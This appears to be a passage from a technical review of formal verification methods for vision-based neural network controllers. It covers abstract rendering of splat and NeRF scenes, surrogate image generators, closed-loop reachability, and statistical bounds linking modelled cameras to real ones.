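Sorting causes loose bounds because an uncertain order lets the same Gaussian take several places in the list. The conference paper illustrates this with two white Gaussians whose effective opacities are 0.8 and 0.5. Their depths are d and d + 1, where d is uncertain by ±1. These ranges overlap, so a verifier that bounds each place in the sorted list separately has to allow either opacity in both places. It therefore bounds the brightness between 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 and 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, which is brighter than white. The true brightness is always 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

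Abstract rendering avoids the sorted list by comparing every pair of depths. The share of light from Gaussian i that reaches the camera is the product, over all Gaussians j, of

1 − aⱼ · [dᵢ > dⱼ],

where the bracket is 1 if j is nearer than i and 0 otherwise. Gaussians behind i contribute a factor of 1, so the product is the same as in the sorted formula. The order in which the renderer adds up the colours does not affect the total. In the example, d cancels from the difference (d + 1) − d, so the verifier can establish which Gaussian is in front and obtains exactly 0.9.

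The same cancellation occurs whenever the camera moves without turning, because all depths then change by the same amount. The preprint gives an example with three Gaussians and a camera that can shift by 0.3 in each coordinate. For one pixel, the upper bound on red was 0.653 with sorting and 0.575 with pairwise comparisons. The highest sampled value was 0.574.

If the camera turns, the order of some pairs can change, and the new formula has no advantage for these pairs. The verifier bounds [d₁ > d₂] and [d₂ > d₁] separately, so its bounds include cases where two Gaussians hide each other and cases where neither hides the other. With opacities of 0.8 and 0.5, interval bounds on the brightness run from 0.5 to 1.3, which is worse than with sorting. Splitting the range of poses increases the number of pairs whose order is certain, which are the pairs the formula helps with.

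The two formulas also differ when depths are exactly equal. Sorting still puts one Gaussian in front, whereas the pairwise formula lets neither hide the other. The proofs of equivalence in both papers omit this case. Ties that occur only as two Gaussians swap order should have little effect on the bounds, which must cover the colours before and after the swap anyway. But a pair that stays tied throughout the range could make the bounds wrong, unless the tool breaks ties by a fixed rule.

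Comparing all pairs also takes a lot of computation. A scene with 100,000 Gaussians has 10 billion ordered pairs, and the calculation applies to every pixel. AbstractSplat divides the image into small tiles and processes the Gaussians in batches on a GPU. In one test on a street scene at 48 × 48 pixels, raising the batch size from 2,000 to 30,000 cut the time from 256 to 91 seconds but increased memory use from 10 to 21 gigabytes.

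### Nesting the colour sum

In the blending formula, a₁ appears in every term, a₂ in every term but the first, and so on. Bounding the terms separately ignores this, as in the example x(1 − x). The conference paper's third technique rewrites the sum as

colour = a₁c₁ + (1 − a₁)(a₂c₂ + (1 − a₂)(a₃c₃ + …)).

Multiplying out the nested form gives the original formula. The tool computes the nested form from back to front, at each step combining one opacity with a colour that depends only on the points further away. If the opacities vary independently, that opacity and colour share no inputs, so the tool loses no information about how they depend on each other.

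Li and colleagues test this on five points with opacities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1, each uncertain by 0.1. The original formula bounds the brightness between 0.780 and 1.029, and the nested form bounds it between 0.826 and 0.926. In 10,000 random samples, the brightness ranged from 0.831 to 0.922. The exact range is 0.827 to 0.926, which the nested bounds nearly match and the samples don't fully cover. In a real scene, the opacities all depend on the same camera pose, so the nested bounds are still somewhat loose.

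The nested form takes longer to bound because each step needs the result of the previous one. It also requires a fixed depth order. NeRFs meet this requirement, but splat scenes in which a turning camera changes the order do not.

### How tight the abstract images are

Li and colleagues measure looseness by the gap between a pixel's upper and lower colour bounds. Red, green and blue each range from 0 to 1, so the gap is at most √3 ≈ 1.73, the distance from black to white. The table shows the conference paper's results, with the gap averaged over all pixels. For comparison, Li and colleagues divided each range of poses into hundreds or thousands of parts, rendered 50 images per part, and recorded each pixel's range of colours. Sampling can miss extreme colours, so the true gap lies between the sampled gap and the computed one.

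| Scene | Camera movement | Image size | Minutes, splats / NeRF | Mean gap, splats | Mean gap, NeRF | Mean gap, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego | 0.1 rad turn | 80 × 80 | 22 / 25 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Chair | 0.1 rad turn | 50 × 50 | 17 / 20 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Drums | 0.1 m | 50 × 50 | 5.3 / 5.8 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| PineTree | 2 m | 72 × 72 | 4.1 / 4.9 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
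| PineTree | 10 m | 72 × 72 | 24 / 28 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Airport | 0.027 rad roll | 160 × 160 | 27 / 35 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Airport | 0.03 rad roll | 160 × 160 | 30 / 43 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Garden | 0.5 m | 100 × 100 | 20 / 11 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Airplane | 2 m | 80 × 80 | 16 / 19 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The bounds were tighter for NeRFs than for splats in every row. Li and colleagues attribute this to the nested sum, which they could not use for splats when the camera turned. But NeRFs also did better in the rows where the camera only shifted, where the depth order is fixed. Differences between the two reconstructions may have contributed, but the paper gives only one sampled value for both.

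Li and colleagues put the over-approximation error compared with sampling at "up to 3%" in their abstract and "no more than 3%" on their project page. They never define this figure, so it is unclear what it measures. It cannot be a limit on the gaps in the table, because for PineTree with a movement of 2 metres, the splat bounds are more than four times as wide as the sampled range. Even as a share of the largest possible distance, 1.73, the excess over sampling is below 3% in only three of the 18 cases and reaches 21% for the airport. The abstract also mentions scenes with up to a million Gaussians, but the largest scene listed in the paper has about 617,000, and the largest in the preprint has about 878,000.

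The preprint contains weaker results. In 10 of its 13 tests, and in 8 of the 18 cases in the conference paper, the gap for the worst pixel was 1.73, so the bounds on that pixel exclude no colour. This measure is harsh, because a pixel at the edge of an object can actually change from dark to bright, and the sampled gap for the worst pixel was often above 1.5. The mean gaps are better evidence of looseness, and some are so large that the bounds give little information about what the camera will record. When the camera in the garden scene could shift by 5 cm, the mean gap was 1.10, compared with 0.08 by sampling. In a city scene, a shift of 2 cm combined with a turn of 0.002 radians gave a mean gap of 1.19, compared with 0.07 by sampling.

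Splitting the range of poses into more parts tightens the bounds, but slowly. For a 10-metre movement in the PineTree scene, using 200 parts instead of 100 lowered the mean gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes. The conference paper reports the same mean gap of 0.47 for this movement in half the time given in the preprint. Two tests on the Lego bulldozer at 80 × 80 pixels took 74 and 138 minutes.

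The method can also bound the rendered images when the scene itself changes. When the positions of the Gaussians in two roadside trees varied by 0.1, the mean gap was 0.27, compared with 0.11 by sampling. For a change of hue in the Lego NeRF, the gap was 0.17, compared with 0.14 by sampling.

### Proofs about recognition networks

The conference paper passes abstract images to three kinds of network and bounds their outputs with CROWN. The first is a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which must recognise an object while the camera circles it. The second is a pose estimator based on GateNet, a network designed for drone racing, whose position error must stay within 20% of the true value. The third is a YOLO object detector, which must report a box with a confidence above a set threshold. The camera moves in a straight line for the pose estimator and the detector.

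In each test, the authors divided the camera's path into short intervals and tried to prove the property for each one. The table compares the share of intervals for which they succeeded with the share in which every sampled image satisfied the property.

| Network | Scene | Correct in samples | Proved | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Airplane, splats | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19.0 |
| ResNet | Car, splats | 96.3% | 76.7% | 14.7 |
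| ResNet | Truck, splats | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16.1 |
| ResNet | Airplane, NeRF | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 |
| ResNet | Car, NeRF | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2.0 |
| GateNet | Airplane, splats | 52.4% | 23.3% | 6.0 |
| GateNet | Truck, splats | 37.6% | 22.2% | 5.2 |
| GateNet | Airplane, NeRF | 46.7% | 37.2% | 1.4 |
| GateNet | Truck, NeRF | 75.1% | 70.0% | 0.9 |
| YOLO | Airplane, splats | 81.5% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
| YOLO | Truck, splats | 47.2% | 42.4% | 6.1 |
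| YOLO | Airplane, NeRF | 92.2% | 80.4% | 2.0 |
| YOLO | Truck, NeRF | 100.0% | 71.0% | 1.1 |

These results look better than one would expect from the mean gaps because the intervals are tiny. In the splat scenes, each interval covers 0.0001 radians, so the full circle requires 62,832 of them. At 40 metres from the airplane, the camera moves about 4 mm in each interval. One proof took about a second, but the whole circle took 19 hours.

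The YOLO property is also weak. It requires a confident box but not one in the right place, and the confidence threshold for the NeRF scenes was only 0.12. Many of the other failures come from the networks, not from loose bounds. The ResNet recognised the NeRF airplane reliably in only a quarter of the intervals, and verification succeeded on most of these.

### The mesh-based baseline

*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier method for computing abstract images, using scenes made of coloured triangles, the standard format in computer graphics. For each triangle and pixel, the method computes a range of colours and a range of depths over all camera positions in a region. It then finds the smallest upper limit on depth among all triangles at each pixel. Any triangle certain to lie further away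 cannot be visible there, so the method discards it and combines the colour ranges of the rest.

Suppose a red triangle covers a pixel from every position at a depth between 10 and 10.5, and a green triangle is at least 20 away. The pixel is then certain to be red. If the red triangle covers the pixel from only some positions, its depth ranges from 10 to infinity. The pixel could then also be green or show the white background, so its colour range widens to everything from black to white.

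Li and colleagues compared AbstractSplat with the triangle method on 49 × 49 images, after converting the triangle scenes to splats. AbstractSplat was 1.3 to 17 times faster. It preserved precision only for the smallest movements, although Li and colleagues state without this qualification that it does so. In a city scene, both methods had a mean gap of 0.11 when the camera could move by 1 cm. At 3 cm, the gap was 0.32 for AbstractSplat and 0.14 for the triangle method. AbstractSplat usually had tighter bounds on the worst pixel, and it can handle a turning camera, which the triangle method cannot.

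The triangle method has been part of a closed-loop verifier from the start, unlike abstract rendering. Habeeb and colleagues applied it to a simulated quadcopter that follows a road and a warehouse robot that follows a line. In each cycle, their tool CamVerif computes an abstract image for the current set of positions and uses α,β-CROWN to find which of three directions the controller could choose. It then moves the set in each direction the controller could choose and checks for collisions. If it finds one, it divides the set further to check whether the collision could happen in a real run.

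CamVerif proved 21 cases safe and found real collisions in 7 others. Five more cases, with a target 25.5 metres away instead of about 10, remained undecided after 20 hours. The longest successful run, for a scene based on a London street, took 82 hours. In that run, the abstract images ruled out no directions at any of the 403 sets of positions examined. The proof therefore seems to hold for any controller that chooses among the three directions, and it provides no evidence about the network's vision. In simpler scenes, the images ruled out about 36% of the directions on average.

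The loop is also simple in that the camera always faces the same way, the state consists only of a position, and the vehicle moves at a constant velocity during each cycle. The controller chooses among a few directions, so a loose abstract image does no harm as long as the choice stays the same. A controller that outputs a continuous steering angle would pass some of the looseness on to the next state.

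### What stands in the way of a closed loop

No published work appears to propagate bounds on splat or NeRF images through a full closed loop. Li and colleagues describe their system as an "open loop vision pipeline" in their conference slides, and both papers leave control to future work. Closed-loop methods instead use simpler images or a learned replacement for the renderer. Estornell and colleagues use flat drawings, and *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* uses a trained state-to-image network.

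Computing time is one obstacle. The classifier tests varied only the angle around the object, but several quantities are usually uncertain at once for a moving vehicle. Suppose a reachable set is 10 cm wide in two directions and its heading is uncertain by 0.01 radians. Covering it with cells of 4 mm and 0.0001 radians, as in the airplane test, would take 25 × 25 × 100 = 62,500 cells. At one second per cell, a single time step would take more than 17 hours. Coarser cells might be enough for some controllers, but the preprint's results show how quickly the bounds can become loose.

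The method also bounds each pixel's colour independently, so it loses the connections between pixels, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge. In a closed loop, the verifier should also preserve the connection between the image and the state. For example, a vehicle left of its path steers right because of the image it receives there. If the verifier keeps only a box of images, it has to combine every position with every steering command, including those that drive the vehicle further off course. This enlarges the reachable set, which makes the next abstract image looser still. The intermediate bounds in abstract rendering are functions of the camera pose, so a verifier might be able to carry them through the controller instead of a box, as Estornell and colleagues do for their drawings.

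The proofs assume that the reconstructed scene is accurate. The reported image quality corresponds to a typical error of about 11% of the brightness range for the airport splats and 3% for PineTree. An abstract image covers everything the renderer can draw from the permitted poses, but it may not contain the photograph a real camera would take. *QuantileGS* (2026) estimates bounds on such rendering errors from data. These bounds are statistical and aim to cover a chosen share of pixels, so simply adding them to an abstract image would not preserve a verifier's guarantee for every pixel.

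## Learned image generators in place of the camera

Bounding a photorealistic renderer takes too long to repeat at every step of a closed loop. A surrogate camera replaces the renderer with a much smaller neural network, trained on examples to generate the image for a given state. Verifiers already support its layers, so it needs no new bounds for geometry, sorting or blending. The resulting proof covers only the images this network generates.

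### The taxiing aircraft

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso et al., 2021) introduced this approach with the taxiing aircraft that later became a competition benchmark. A camera on the wing of a Cessna films the runway. A network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a fixed formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. The network's input has 8 × 16 greyscale pixels.

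The surrogate camera is a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), in which a generator learns to produce images for given states while a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane. Besides the state, the generator takes two random numbers, called latent variables, as input. They mainly represent the position along the runway, which affects whether a dash of the centre line is visible.

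Most verifiers at the time could not handle the convolutional generator, so Katz and colleagues trained a plain ReLU network with four layers of 256 neurons to imitate it. A network of this size trained directly against the second network seemed to produce only images from between the dashes.

Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs. Katz and colleagues divided the state space into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each 17 centimetres by about half a degree. For each cell, a branch-and-bound verifier computed the range of possible steering angles to within 0.0001. The equations of motion then gave a box of next states, and every cell that overlapped the box counted as a successor. If the set of reachable cells is the same at two consecutive steps, it never changes again, so the method can prove properties for unlimited time.

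The controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from any position on it, provided the heading error is reasonably small. The starting states without a proof are near the edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards. From any start within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the correct heading, the reachable set shrinks to a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

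### Why the random input loosens the bounds

Suppose the combined network estimates the aircraft's position as s + 0.3z, where s is the true position and z is a latent variable between −0.8 and 0.8. If s lies between 1 and 1.1 metres, the estimate lies between 0.76 and 1.34 metres, a range 0.58 metres wide. Making the range of s ten times smaller only reduces this width to 0.49 metres, because z contributes 0.48 metres. Splitting the range of z doesn't remove this spread, because the property has to hold for every value of z.

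In a closed loop, the verifier also allows new latent values at every step, so the proof has to cover sequences in which the surroundings jump from one extreme to the other between consecutive images. Unrolling the loop adds another set of latent inputs for each step.

It is also unclear how wide the range of z should be. Katz and colleagues trained their generator on values between −1 and 1 but verified only those between −0.8 and 0.8, because images near the limits often contained artefacts. A later benchmark for emergency braking uses four latent variables with a normal distribution, which has no limits, but the verifier covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01. All four variables fall within this range in only about four of every billion random draws, so the proofs cover very little of the variation that the generator can produce. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based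 Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) uses a different generative model, a variational autoencoder, to give the latent space more structure.

### Composing and unrolling the loop

The bounds on the steering angle in the taxiing study were almost exact, so the reachable sets were loose for other reasons. Cai, Fan and Bak identify two in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*.

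The first problem is that the original method bounds the action and the motion separately. Suppose a state x lies between 1 and 2, and the controller returns −0.5x. The next state, x − 0.5x, lies between 0.5 and 1. Bounding the action first gives −1 to −0.5, and adding this to the range of x gives 0 to 1.5, which is three times as wide as the true range. Composition solves this by appending the equations of motion to the network, so the verifier bounds the next state directly.

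For the taxiing aircraft, this did not work with α,β-CROWN. The equations contain the tangent of the steering angle, and the verifier's initial bounds on the angle were loose enough to extend beyond 90 degrees, where the tangent is unbounded. Cai and colleagues therefore used nnenum, a verifier that computes the exact output set of a ReLU network. It returns star sets, which are regions described by linear inequalities and which preserve the relationship between input and output. They then computed the next states using a linear approximation of the motion with an error bound.

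The second cause is rounding. After each step, the method replaces the reachable set with all the cells it touches. Unrolling two steps into one network halves how often this happens. From a single starting cell, the original method reached 55 cells after two steps, composition alone reached 40, and composition with two-step unrolling reached 25. The sets that remained in the long run contained 661, 383 and 240 cells, respectively. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, only the two-step method could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. But unrolling the second step increased the computing time from 51 hours to 3,955 hours.

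The emergency braking system is a harder test, in which a car must stop before hitting a stationary vehicle. The controller receives 32 × 32 greyscale images and the car's speed. Since the equations of motion are linear, Cai and colleagues could append them to the network and use α,β-CROWN. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. The table shows how many cells they proved safe by unrolling one, two or three steps.

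| Control updates per second | Cells with a simulated collision | Proved, 1 step | Proved, 2 steps | Proved, 3 steps | Undecided after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

With 20 updates per second and no unrolling, the method could not prove even the easiest cell safe, where the car is almost 60 metres away and moves at 0.3 metres per second or less. Such a car stops within 3 centimetres, but some of the starting states cross into the neighbouring cell during the first step, and rounding then counts that whole cell as reachable. This repeats at each step until the computed set reaches the obstacle.

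Fewer updates mean less rounding, so the slower controllers are easier to verify, even though they collide from slightly more cells. But a proof about a slower controller does not apply to the faster one. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found the same effect for the taxiing aircraft. They could verify 90% of cells with one update per second, 76% with ten, and none with a hundred. Their method for controllers that react continuously gave 84%, but this figure depends on error bounds that α,β-CROWN and nnenum could neither confirm nor refute for about 80% of cells.

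Cai and colleagues also tested a version with colour images and self-attention layers, at ten updates per second. Its images have 24 times as many pixel values as the taxiing images. Three-step unrolling left 7.8% of cells undecided and took 3,609 hours.

### A generator without random input

*Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the latent variables. Its surrogate camera maps each state to exactly one 96 × 96 greyscale image, so all variation in the images comes from the states. In the example with s + 0.3z, the width of the estimate would fall from 0.58 metres to 0.1 metres. A 2026 revision, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, changes the training and adds a rule for splitting starting sets.

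An image can be accurate on average and still mislead the controller. If the world model draws a pole two pixels too far to the left, most pixels remain correct, but the controller may push the cart in the wrong direction. The training therefore minimises a loss with two parts:

average of w · (Î − I)² over all pixels + λ · (C(Î) − C(I))².

Here I is the real image, Î the generated one, and C the controller. The weight w is larger for pixels that affect the action. To find these pixels, Geng and colleagues cover parts of the image and measure how much the action changes. Their first version gave dark pixels more weight because the important objects in its benchmarks were dark. The second part of the loss penalises differences between the controller's actions on the two images, with λ = 0.1 in the revision. In the first version, adding this part reduced the deviation between runs with real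 and generated images by 9% to 24%. It also makes the world model specific to one controller, so a new controller would need a newly trained model.

The four benchmarks are CartPole, Pendulum, a braking system and MountainCar, in which a car climbs out of a valley. Each run lasts 20 steps. Geng and colleagues measure each run's robustness, the margin by which it meets its specification. In the braking benchmark, the car must stop without a collision and at most 3.5 metres from the vehicle ahead. Robustness is the smaller of two numbers: the shortest distance during the run, and 3.5 metres minus the final distance. A car that stops 2 metres away has a robustness of 1.5 metres. For a set of starting states, the verifier computes an interval that contains every possible robustness. If the whole interval is above zero, the specification holds for the entire set.

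With the same verifier and starting sets, these intervals were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a cGAN, and the reachable sets over all steps were 2 to 637 times smaller. Part of this advantage comes from verifying fewer images, which is reasonable for simulated games such as CartPole, where the state fully determines the image. On a real road, the light can change while the state stays the same, and a proof that uses a deterministic model does not cover this variation.

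### Splitting where the actions diverge

For large starting sets, the bounds are usually still too loose, so the verifier has to divide the sets into parts. Geng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of undecided parts. Mixed parts contain both successful and failing starts, so the verifier has to split them however tight the bounds are. In loose parts, all starts have the same outcome, but the bounds are too wide to prove it. A Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted to simulated runs, determines the order in which the verifier examines the parts.

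The verifier must also choose which state variable to split. Halving all four variables of CartPole at once creates 16 parts, many of which may be unnecessary. Action-guided splitting uses simulations to estimate how much each variable makes the controller's actions diverge during a run, and prioritises the variable with the largest effect.

This can differ from the variable that matters most to the specification or to the current action. The cart's velocity, for example, is not visible in a single image and has little direct effect on the robustness. But an uncertainty of 0.5 metres per second in the velocity adds 20 centimetres of uncertainty to the cart's position after 0.4 seconds, so the later images also vary. Action-guided splitting chose the velocity in 34% of its splits on CartPole, compared with 6% for a rule based on robustness.

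The table shows the share of the starting set still undecided after 400 seconds for the benchmarks with two state variables and 800 seconds for those with four. All four rules use the Gaussian process.

| Benchmark | State variables | Halve all variables | Halve the widest | Split by robustness | Action-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | 1.01% | 1.01% | 1.01% | 1.01% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 20.44% | 12.64% | 4.29% | 4.31% |
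| CartPole | 4 | 21.88% | 17.94% | 63.36% | 8.18% |
| Braking | 4 | 80.55% | 76.39% | 60.96% | 55.55% |

On CartPole, action-guided splitting left an undecided share of 8.18%, compared with 21.88% for halving every variable and more than twice as much for the next best rule as for action-guided splitting. With two state variables, action-guided splitting had no clear advantage over the best simple rule. More than half of the braking set remained undecided, although the set covers only distances from 6 to 8 metres and speeds from 6 to 6.4 metres per second. The other two braking variables are the strength of the brakes and a base deceleration, which are constant during a run but not precisely known. They are not visible in the camera images, but they affect the distance in later images, and 53% of the action-guided splits were on these two variables.

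### Where the remaining looseness comes from

To find the source of the remaining error, Geng and colleagues computed reachable sets in three ways for ten starting boxes. The first approximated the true sets with 4,096 simulated runs. The second used the true range of actions, estimated on a dense grid, and bounded only the motion. The third bounded both the motion and the vision part (the world model and the controller). The difference in width between the third and second sets is how much the vision part adds.

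On average, the vision part caused 67% to 78% of the excess width, depending on the benchmark. Its share was 36% to 62% for boxes 1% as wide as the full starting set in each variable, and 83% to 96% for boxes 10% as wide. More precise bounds on the motion would therefore help little with large boxes. The experiment doesn't show whether generating the image or processing it in the controller causes more of the error.

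Slower bounding methods can reduce this error. Geng and colleagues normally use a fast form of linear bound propagation, which gave reachable sets with an average width of 0.624 on the braking system. CROWN reduced the average width to 0.231 but took 53 to 70 times as long, and dividing a starting set requires thousands of verifier runs.

### Random inputs with a physical meaning

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), who developed CLIPPER, treat the latent variables differently in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They keep a random input but give it a physical meaning. In their model of the emergency braking system, this input is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The range of the input then defines exactly which conditions a proof covers.

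Their world model first turns the state into a set of feature maps, which determine the geometry of the scene. The sun's height z changes these maps only through

(1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z),

where h is a feature map and γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant. The model applies the same kind of change to the final image before its last nonlinear operation. This lets the sun change the brightness and colour of the scene while the position of the vehicle ahead depends mainly on the state. The only new operation for the verifier is the product, which it bounds with McCormick planes. The model has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the colour cGAN of Cai and colleagues, which was too large to verify on an H100 GPU with 20 updates per second.

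With the new model, Akinwande and colleagues proved 4,677 of the 10,000 cells safe and found collisions in another 3,498. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. The proofs allow the sun to move from the horizon to directly overhead between two images 0.05 seconds apart, which makes the task harder than necessary. Treating the sun's height as a constant state variable, as Geng and colleagues do for the strength of the brakes, would exclude these jumps but add another variable to split.

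Akinwande and colleagues also settled all 10,000 cells of the older grey benchmark, using the original cGAN and its narrow latent range. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found collisions in the other 3,464, which took 1,043 GPU-hours. Most of the proofs, 3,774, came from backward analysis. This method computes the reachable set up to an intermediate step, then works backwards from the collision states to show that no state in the set can reach them. Unrolling several steps settled only three cells. They have not determined why unrolling contributed so little, but they applied it only to cells that simpler methods had left open.

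For the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues had to replace the controller's attention layers, which estimate the distance, with convolutional ones, because attention is still hard to bound. In a comparison with about 10 GPU-hours per network, they proved 120 cells with the convolutional version, 55 with an attention network of similar size, and 10 with one as large as the original. The large attention network was the most accurate, with an average distance error of 17 centimetres compared with 38 for the other two.

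## From the modelled camera to the real one

Verifiers prove properties of a loop in which a formula, a renderer or a trained network stands in for the camera. The conclusion that the machine itself is safe needs three premises:

- The modelled loop is safe.
- In every relevant state, the controller's action on the real image is within e of its action on the modelled image.
- The loop stays safe even if every action is off by up to e.

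A verifier can prove that the modelled loop is safe. It can often also prove that the loop tolerates an action error of size e, by adding a disturbance of that size to the action and repeating the proof. It is harder to show that the real camera keeps the action error within e, because nobody has a formula for a real camera in real surroundings. The equations of motion need a similar argument, since they also only approximate the machine.

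### How action errors add up

Suppose the real and the modelled machine start in the same state, and each action error moves the next state by at most e = 0.05. Let d be the distance between the two machines, and suppose the loop multiplies any existing distance by at most q per step. Then

next d ≤ q·d + 0.05.

If q is 0.8, the distance is at most 0.05 after one step, 0.09 after two and 0.122 after three. It always stays below 0.05/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25, so the real machine is safe if the modelled one keeps at least 0.25 away from every unsafe state. If q is 1.1, the distance can reach 0.05 × (1.1²⁰ − 1)/0.1 ≈ 2.9 after 20 steps and 58 after 50 with the same action error.

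A feedback loop can correct deviations, but it cannot correct a constant perception error. The taxiing aircraft studied by Katz and colleagues steers in proportion to its estimated position and heading. If the position estimate is always off by 1 metre, the aircraft settles 1 metre from the centre line.

With q = 0.8, the real machine can drift up to 0.25 from the modelled one and receive images from states that the modelled one never visits. The limit on the action error therefore has to hold throughout the modelled reachable set, widened by 0.25 in every direction. If it does, the real machine cannot leave the widened set.

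### Similar images, different actions

One way to support the limit on the action error is to show that the generated images resemble real ones. Katz and colleagues measured this for their runway generator. For each of the 10,000 training images, they used a verifier to find the closest image the generator can produce for the same state. The distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, so changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. Their recall metric is the share of training images within a chosen distance of a generated one.

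The metric clearly separated the chosen generator from the rejected one, which had been trained directly. On its worst image, the chosen generator drew the edge of the runway at a slightly wrong angle, while the rejected one left out large parts of a dash in the centre line.

Katz and colleagues computed recall only on the recorded images, taken along 200 metres of runway in a flight simulator, and not on images held back from training. They left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof does not cover a real image that differs even slightly from every generated one.

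A small pixel error doesn't guarantee a small action error either. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* compares two surrogate cameras for MountainCar, one trained with the penalty on differences in the controller's actions and one without. The camera trained without it had a slightly lower mean squared pixel error (0.0023 versus 0.0029) but a much higher average action error (0.248 versus 0.018).

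Measuring the action error directly is therefore better. With the penalty, it averaged between 0.013 and 0.025 on the four benchmarks. An average does not limit the worst case, though. The brake command in the braking benchmark lies between 0 and 1, so an average error of 0.025 could mean that the controller gives the correct command on 39 images out of 40 and is wrong by the full range on the other. In addition, the "real" images in these tests came from simulators. The paper suggests, as future work, a statistical bound on how far the surrogate loop deviates from the real one.

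### Error bounds from recorded runs

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a limit that holds with a chosen probability. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to systems in which a network estimates a few quantities from the image and a separate controller uses the estimates. The paper treats the camera and the network together as a black box that returns the true value plus an error, so its method needs no image generator.

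Suppose engineers record the largest estimation error in each of 99 runs. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded value. Formally, the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability.

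The verifier then treats the estimation error as a disturbance within this limit and computes reachable sets as usual. Waite and colleagues prove that these sets contain the entire next run with a probability of at least 95%. Basing the limit on the largest error in each run reduces the number of recorded runs needed. If each of 100 time steps had its own limit, adding the failure probabilities would give the same overall guarantee only if each limit held with a probability of 99.95%, which would require at least 1,999 recorded runs.

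A single limit for all states is often too loose, because perception errors depend on the state. Images blur at high speed, for example, and *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes that errors grow towards the edge of the camera's field of view. Waite and colleagues therefore divide the state space into regions with separate limits. With ten regions and an overall guarantee of 95%, each limit must hold with 99.5% probability, which requires at least 199 runs. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) also lets the confidence level vary between regions. Its reachable sets are much smaller than those obtained with limits that depend only on time, both for an image-based mountain car and for a small racing car with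 a laser scanner.

The 95% is an average over all runs. If 4% of runs take place in fog, the limit can fail in every one of them without violating the guarantee. The guarantee lapses if the starting states, the surroundings or the controller change. *When Environments Shift* (2026) points out that changes in traffic or visibility have this effect. Waite and colleagues require the recorded runs to use the same controller that they verify. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses a related problem with learned models of motion, where a new controller designed using the error limit visits different states and so invalidates the limit. The paper restricts how much the model error can grow with each controller update.

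If the only question is how often the machine crashes, counting crashes is simpler. Fifty-nine runs without a crash show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of runs from the same distribution are safe. With an error limit and a proof, engineers can also check a different safety requirement without recording new runs, and they know that an accident requires an error above the limit.

All of this depends on recordings with known true states, which are easy to obtain in a simulator but hard to obtain in the real world. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, that guarantees built on such data hold only within a narrow range of operating conditions.

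### Contracts between perception and control

The methods so far start from the errors perception makes. A perception contract also accounts for the errors the controller can tolerate. For every true state x, it specifies a set M(x) of estimates the controller might receive. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) requires two properties. Correctness means the loop is safe whichever estimates from M(x) the controller receives. Conformance means the real estimates always lie in M(x). If both hold for all states the system can reach, the system is safe.

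Proving correctness is an ordinary verification problem that involves no images. Conformance relates an estimate to the true state behind an image, and Mitra and colleagues conclude that network verifiers cannot prove it. A camera model would relate images to states, but the proof would again apply only to the modelled camera. Engineers therefore test conformance on data.

Li and colleagues fit a contract to sampled estimates and then check correctness. If the check fails, they divide the starting states, remove lighting conditions that cause large errors, and fit a new contract. They applied this method to a landing aircraft and a racing drone, using the actual perception software with simulated images.

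The aircraft begins its approach 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. A network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric algorithm computes the aircraft's pose from them. After 12 rounds, the method had found a set of lighting conditions for which the contract is correct. It excluded some conditions with nearly normal ambient light because glare from the sun hid the key points, and kept others with dim ambient light because sunlight compensated for the dimness.

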